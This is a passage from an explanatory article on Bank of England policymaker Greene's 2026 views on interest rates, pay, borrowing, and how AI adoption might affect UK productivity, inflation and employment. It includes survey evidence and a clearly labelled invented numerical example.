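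Weak consumer spending could support either side. If people were saving because inflation had hurt them, Greene wrote, the Bank should get inflation down quickly. If they feared losing their jobs, it should keep rates lower. She called this an unsolved puzzle and asked for research on who was spending and on what.

Through the early summer the data supported the majority. Inflation fell to 2.6 per cent in June, and in July Greene acknowledged "scant evidence of second-round effects", though she still expected some. Her argument was hard to refute on those grounds, because she wanted to act before such evidence appeared. Swati Dhingra, another external member, wanted to wait until late 2026, when the MPC would know more about the following year's pay deals, and thought there would still be time to act.

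### Pay, slack and borrowing

In *Learning about earnings*, a speech at the London School of Economics on 20 October 2026, Greene explained why she thought waiting was a mistake. Firms would agree most of their 2027 pay deals in January and April, and the Bank's own pay survey would not come out until February. Since rate changes take time to work, a committee that waited for this evidence would act too late. When she spoke, wholesale gas cost almost three times as much as at the start of the year, and oil almost twice as much.

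She also revised her own position in the speech. In June she had been more worried about firms raising prices than about workers winning higher pay, because she expected slack in the labour market (more people looking for work than firms needed) to hold pay down. In October she questioned how much slack there was, since the wider economy had been surprisingly resilient. She added that the Bank had overestimated pay growth from the financial crisis until the pandemic and underestimated it afterwards.

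The June minutes show how much room there was for disagreement:

- Regular private-sector pay was growing by 2.9 per cent a year, close to the 3 per cent or so that Greene considers compatible with the inflation target. After adjusting for changes in the mix of industries, Bank staff put it about half a percentage point higher.
- Firms expected to raise pay by 3.4 per cent over the next year. (In 2025 they had told the Bank's regional agents to expect settlements of 3.7 per cent and then paid 4 per cent.)
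- Vacancies had fallen by 2.6 per cent in three months, which points to more slack, but unemployment had also fallen, to 4.9 per cent.
- The economy had grown by 0.6 per cent in the first quarter, although staff thought the underlying figure was nearer 0.2 per cent.

Her evidence on borrowing was newer. Lenders had advanced £23.6 billion in mortgages in August and £2.5 billion in consumer credit, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England's Greene Questions Rate Restraint as Borrowing Holds Up* (2026). Greene concluded that these figures did not show policy to be "meaningfully restrictive". But they don't rule that out either, because gross mortgage lending includes refinancing of existing loans, and she acknowledged that lending for house purchases had fallen since the war began.

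### The November rise

On 5 November the committee voted 8–1 to raise Bank Rate to 4 per cent, with Mann preferring 4.25 per cent, as EconoTimes' *Bank of England Raises Rate to 4% in 8-1 Vote With Inflation* (2026) reported. It was the first rise since Greene's first meeting. Inflation had climbed to 3.5 per cent in September. At that month's meeting the Bank warned that inflation might pass 4 per cent in early 2027, and by November the forecast was close to 5 per cent, according to ActionForex's *BoE Hikes to 4% as Inflation Forecast Nears 5%, but MPC Divides* (2026).

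The majority now supported the rise that Greene had wanted since June, but not entirely for her reasons. Danske Bank's *Bank of England* (2026) attributed the decision to the size and persistence of the energy shock and to a more resilient economy, and noted only limited evidence of second-round effects so far. Members who had voted to hold could say that they had always promised to act if the shock got worse, but they acted before second-round effects had clearly appeared, as Greene had urged. The committee feared that firms had been absorbing higher costs through thinner margins and energy contracts fixed in advance, and that neither would last.

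Changing interest rates by a quarter point in June would probably have made little difference to an inflation forecast of almost 5 per cent. The pay settlements in early 2027 will be a better test of her argument, though the November rise will make it harder to tell what would have happened without it.

In June the Treasury Committee had asked her whether monetary policy had been too easy. She agreed that inflation had lasted longer than expected and that output had held up better than the Bank had forecast, both of which support her dissents. But she said she would be "cautious" about that conclusion, because nobody can measure the neutral rate and the risk of a sharp downturn had been real. She wrote that she and her colleagues had weighed the same risks differently. Her answer was diplomatic but also fair, since she had voted for several of the cuts herself. On 3 December she was blunter,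 acknowledging that the Bank was behind the curve and hinting at further tightening, according to *BoE-Mitglied Greene warnt, dass die Bank hinterherhinkt, deutet weitere Straffung an* (2026), a report on the German site FinanzNachrichten.

### A second term

Rachel Reeves, the Labour Chancellor, reappointed Greene in November 2025. In June 2026, Greene told the Treasury Committee that she intended to serve the full term, and used the committee's questionnaire to criticise how the MPC works.

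The Bank had changed its methods after a review by Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. It now relies less on a single central forecast and more on scenarios, and each member publishes a paragraph explaining their vote. Greene supported both changes but thought they might discourage members from trying to convince one another. Members could pick the scenario closest to what they already believed, vote, write their 200 words "and call it a day". She wanted a regular meeting at which all nine members would work on a joint explanation. She also insisted that members must be free to use their own words and whatever evidence had influenced them. She complained that some of the Bank's modelling tools were outdated, and said it could use external members more to explain policy to the public.

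Her prediction that tokenised deposits will overtake stablecoins is also partly about monetary policy. Tokenised deposits would stay in regulated banks, with deposit insurance, so changes in Bank Rate would still affect the people holding them. Stablecoins could move money outside that system. She wrote that the main obstacle is the lack of a common standard for connecting banks' networks, a problem she expects banks to solve.

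Greene has taken on one new commercial role, as a non-executive director of Trastor, a property investment company in Greece, which she once forecast would leave the euro. The MPC discussed the appointment and disclosed it in its March 2026 minutes. Trastor's board meets ten times a year, mostly remotely, and she told MPs that the company has no exposure to the UK.

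## Her views on artificial intelligence and productivity

Greene expects most of the coming supply shocks to be bad. In her June 2026 questionnaire, she told MPs that artificial intelligence (AI) was the one positive supply shock on the horizon and would be "both transformational and disruptive", and she asked the Bank to do more research on it. She called its widespread adoption the greatest upside risk to the UK and world economies, meaning the biggest reason they might do better than expected.

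Greene still expected UK productivity to grow more slowly than the Bank's February 2026 forecast, which had growth picking up to just under 1 per cent. Between 1990 and 2006, rising productivity added about 2.4 per cent a year to what the UK economy could produce, according to *Can AI make Cutlery?*, a speech Governor Andrew Bailey gave in Sheffield in May 2026. Greene pointed out that productivity growth had been weak for more than 15 years and that the Bank had repeatedly forecast a recovery that had yet to clearly appear.

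The productivity data were hard to interpret. When orders are low, firms keep staff who have less to do, so output per worker falls even though the workers are no less capable. Greene accepted the Bank's view that this explained much of the recent weakness in the official figures, which by itself would be a reason to expect a recovery. Depending on the measure of employment, productivity had either weakened further or rebounded fairly strongly. The technology consultant Carl Heaton reports in *Half a per cent in three years* (2026) that by November the Bank was trying to explain a pick-up in productivity since early 2024. Greene may therefore have been too pessimistic in June.

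Greene expects AI to eventually raise potential growth, and with it what she calls the economy's "speed limit". But she wrote that firms would first have to "completely restructure their processes and operations", and that this could take longer than the three years the Bank's forecasts cover. She called the time frame "incredibly uncertain".

Greene expects adoption of AI to be gradual and uneven across industries because firms must make costly changes to gain much from it. An insurer, for example, might buy a system that can assess a claim in a minute. If a manager still has to approve every payment, and does so once a week, customers wait almost as long as before and the insurer needs nearly as many staff. To gain much, the insurer has to change who approves what, retrain people and probably replace an old claims database.

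### Why AI could raise inflation first

Greene thought that firms' spending on AI might be "somewhat inflationary at the margin", because they pay for software, consultants and training straight away, which adds to demand, while the extra output comes later. She also noted that optimism about AI had pushed up share prices around the world, and that shareholders who feel richer may spend more.

The numbers below are invented. Suppose that an economy can produce £1,000 billion of goods and services a year without adding to inflation, and that people want to buy exactly that much. AI then changes both sides by these amounts, in billions of pounds:

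| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment in AI | +6 | +6 | +4 |
| Spending out of share gains | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| Spending out of higher incomes | 0 | +2 | +9 |
| Total extra demand | +8 | +10 | +14 |
| Extra output the economy can produce | +1 | +4 | +18 |
| Demand minus output | +7 | +6 | −4 |

In years 1 and 3 people want to buy more than the economy can comfortably produce, which pushes inflation up. By year 6 the position has reversed. (The example ignores imports. If British firms buy American chips and software, part of the early demand goes to America.)

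The reversal comes after the Bank's forecast period ends. Greene did not say what this means for interest rates, but her timing implies that AI is, if anything, a reason for slightly higher rates over the next three years, even though it should make the economy less prone to inflation in the long run.

Philip Lane, a member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, looked at another source of early demand in *AI and monetary policy*, a speech he gave in Rome in July (Lane, 2026). If households understood at once that AI would make them permanently better off, they would start spending the extra income before they earned it. In the example, they might spend an extra £5 billion in year 1, which would widen the gap from £7 billion to £12 billion.

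Lane doubted that this would happen on any scale. People are slow to change their spending habits, and they don't know whether AI will raise their income or take their job. He thought it more plausible that they would learn about the gains as they arrived, in which case the early rise in inflation would be "strongly diminished".

Lane's objection to Greene's argument is only partial. Her investment channel works as long as firms place the orders, whatever households believe, and her stock-market channel needs optimistic investors, who already exist. Lane's reasoning is a stronger objection to the view of Jonathan Haskel, the former MPC member whose work on Brexit Greene had cited in 2023. Robinson reported in *AI Boom Doesn't Justify Lower Rates* that Haskel thought an AI boom would not justify looser policy, because central banks' models assume that consumers spend in anticipation of greater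 wealth. Lane said it was hardly realistic to assume that households know so much about the future.

There is probably no general answer to whether higher productivity raises or lowers inflation. In a Bank staff working paper, *Productivity and inflation dynamics* (2026), the effect depends on how much and when supply and demand each move, and on how the central bank responds.

### What Bailey said in November

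On 9 November 2026 Bailey told an audience in Zurich that AI investment was part of the reason the UK economy had held up better than expected. He singled out business services but gave no estimate, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026). Investment Week's *BoE's Bailey* (2026) summarised him as saying that AI was already starting to benefit the economy.

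Bailey was talking about investment, so his remark does not necessarily contradict Greene, who had written in June that any effects had been modest so far. An AI project adds to economic activity when a firm spends money on it, whether or not it ever makes anyone more productive, and Greene had predicted this kind of early boost to demand.

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published on 5 November, gave stronger than expected activity as one reason for that day's rate rise. If Bailey was right that AI investment contributed to that strength, it may have played a small part in the decision.

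Bailey also warned that investors might be paying for gains that would arrive late or never. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that he saw a loss of public trust as another risk. If share prices fell because the gains were late, the extra spending by shareholders would reverse, and so would Greene's short-run argument.

### The survey evidence

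Greene took her evidence mainly from the Decision Maker Panel, whose members are chief financial officers of small, medium and large UK businesses. She wrote that around 90 per cent of firms had seen no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the past three years. Fewer than half expected a productivity gain over the next three years, and a similar share expected some job losses.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), working with the Bank of England and other central banks, put these questions to executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI*. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or senior finance managers. Across the four countries, 69 per cent of firms used AI, most commonly to generate text. More than 90 per cent reported no effect on employment, and 89 per cent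 reported no effect on productivity.

The researchers asked executives because nobody knows enough to predict what AI will do in every corner of the economy, whereas managers know a good deal about their own firms. It's a sensible approach, with some obvious weaknesses:

- An executive has to guess how the firm would have done without AI. It is easy to round a small gain down to nothing.
- The researchers define productivity as sales per employee. A firm that uses AI to cut its costs and then its prices may produce more without selling more in pounds.
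- The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so some may not know how much their staff use it.
- Firms that don't exist yet can't answer a survey, though they may end up making the best use of AI.

The answers were also at least five months old when Greene cited them.

She left out a more hopeful result. On average, executives in the four countries expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.25 per cent. Yotzov and colleagues regard 1.4 per cent as a sizeable improvement after a long period of weak growth. That is a little under half a percentage point a year, which is large compared with a Bank forecast of just under 1 per cent. The average can be this high even though fewer than half of firms expect a gain, because a minority with high hopes can pull it up.

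In newer UK figures from the Bank's November report, quoted by Heaton, DMP firms estimated that AI had made them about 0.5% more productive over three years. The Bank put AI's contribution at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024, and found evidence of only a "modest" AI-driven rise in productivity growth. It considered AI as one of three explanations for the pick-up. Heaton adds that the sector best placed to benefit had not seen a surge in productivity.

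Nine in ten firms report no effect from AI, yet the average gain is half a per cent. If only a tenth of firms had gained anything, their average gain would have to be about 5 per cent. This calculation is rough, since the two figures may come from different rounds of the survey and the Bank may give large firms more weight. But it suggests that a few firms have gained a lot from AI, perhaps because they have already done the reorganising that Greene describes.

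### Jobs

Greene was reluctant to predict how AI would affect employment. She expected it to make some tasks obsolete and perhaps displace workers in some areas. She thought it could also create work, such as adapting AI systems to particular firms, and cited some evidence that employers wanted more people with AI skills. She thought the effects on employment had also been small so far.

Executives in the four-country survey expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over three years, equivalent to about 1.75 million jobs. The researchers also surveyed employees in the United States, who expected an increase of 0.5 per cent at their firms. Executives decide on hiring, which is a reason to give their forecast more weight, but they can't see the jobs that other firms will create.

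Bailey had noticed some reduced hiring by February 2026 and thought AI might explain part of it, according to Newsquawk's *BoE Governor Bailey (Q&A), asked about AI adoption's impact on productivity* (2026). When MPs asked about China, Greene, who no longer expected consumers to lead a recovery there, said AI might threaten Chinese jobs too, particularly because the country's labour market is so flexible.

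### Does fast progress in AI weaken her argument?

Greene's claim is about how quickly firms can reorganise. She has not said that AI systems are weak or will improve slowly, and her claim does not require either. Bailey made the same distinction in Sheffield. Bruce (2026), in *BoE's Bailey says AI productivity boost may take time to emerge*, quoted him as saying that a new model now lasts around three to four months, but that this "does not tell us how rapidly AI will shift the productivity numbers". Bailey (2026) expected AI to be the next general-purpose technology, one that changes work in most industries, as electricity did. Past technologies of this kind had needed further inventions and new skills before they raised productivity.

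Other sources support her view. In November, economists told Kevin Warsh, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, that firms set the pace of AI adoption and that AI use was "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). In the UK, The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* estimates that closing the gap between firms' ambitions for AI and their results could add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

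Still, how much a firm has to reorganise depends partly on how capable the AI is. People have to redesign the work around a system that only drafts letters, but one that can carry out a long task by itself could rewrite the insurer's old claims software, or handle a claim from start to finish much as a new employee would. New firms can also build around AI from the start and take customers from those that haven't. However, a manager who expects a better model in four months has a reason to put off an expensive overhaul, and a better model doesn't settle who is liable when it wrongly rejects a claim.

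So rapid progress weakens her timetable more than her basic argument. She gave no particular evidence for a delay of more than three years. The survey can't provide it, because firms were describing an earlier period when AI systems were much less capable. Yotzov and colleagues themselves warn that even sophisticated extrapolation from the recent past is prone to major errors.

The timing of AI's gains matters for interest rates. If the extra output and incomes of year 6 in the invented example arrived in year 3, and the other year 3 figures stayed the same, demand would be £1 billion below what the economy could produce instead of £6 billion above it. AI would then be a reason for slightly lower rates within the Bank's forecast period. Greene at least allowed for this when she called the time frame very uncertain.

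### AI at the Bank of England

Greene has also talked about AI as a tool for central banks. At a conference in London in June 2025, she said the Bank was testing it for purposes including early warnings of financial crises, labour market analysis and clearer communications. AI had produced useful short-term predictions of the direction of consumer prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Help Predict Inflation, Bank of England's Greene Says* (2025). She called the opportunities for tracking the economy "massive" but cautioned that the stakes were high for central banks that used AI in monetary policy.

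A good short-term forecast is of limited use to the MPC because its decisions take time to affect the economy. The committee needs more help with abrupt changes, which standard models handle badly, as Greene told MPs in 2023. In 2026 she cited a machine-learning model of inflation that Bank researchers had published in 2025 as one of several new tools for studying effects that the main forecasting framework usually misses.

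The Bank itself has been slow to adopt AI. Bailey described its use as limited and said that bringing it into everyday work "will take some time", according to eWeek's *Bank of England Governor Reckons AI Unlikely to Cause 'Mass Unemployment'*.
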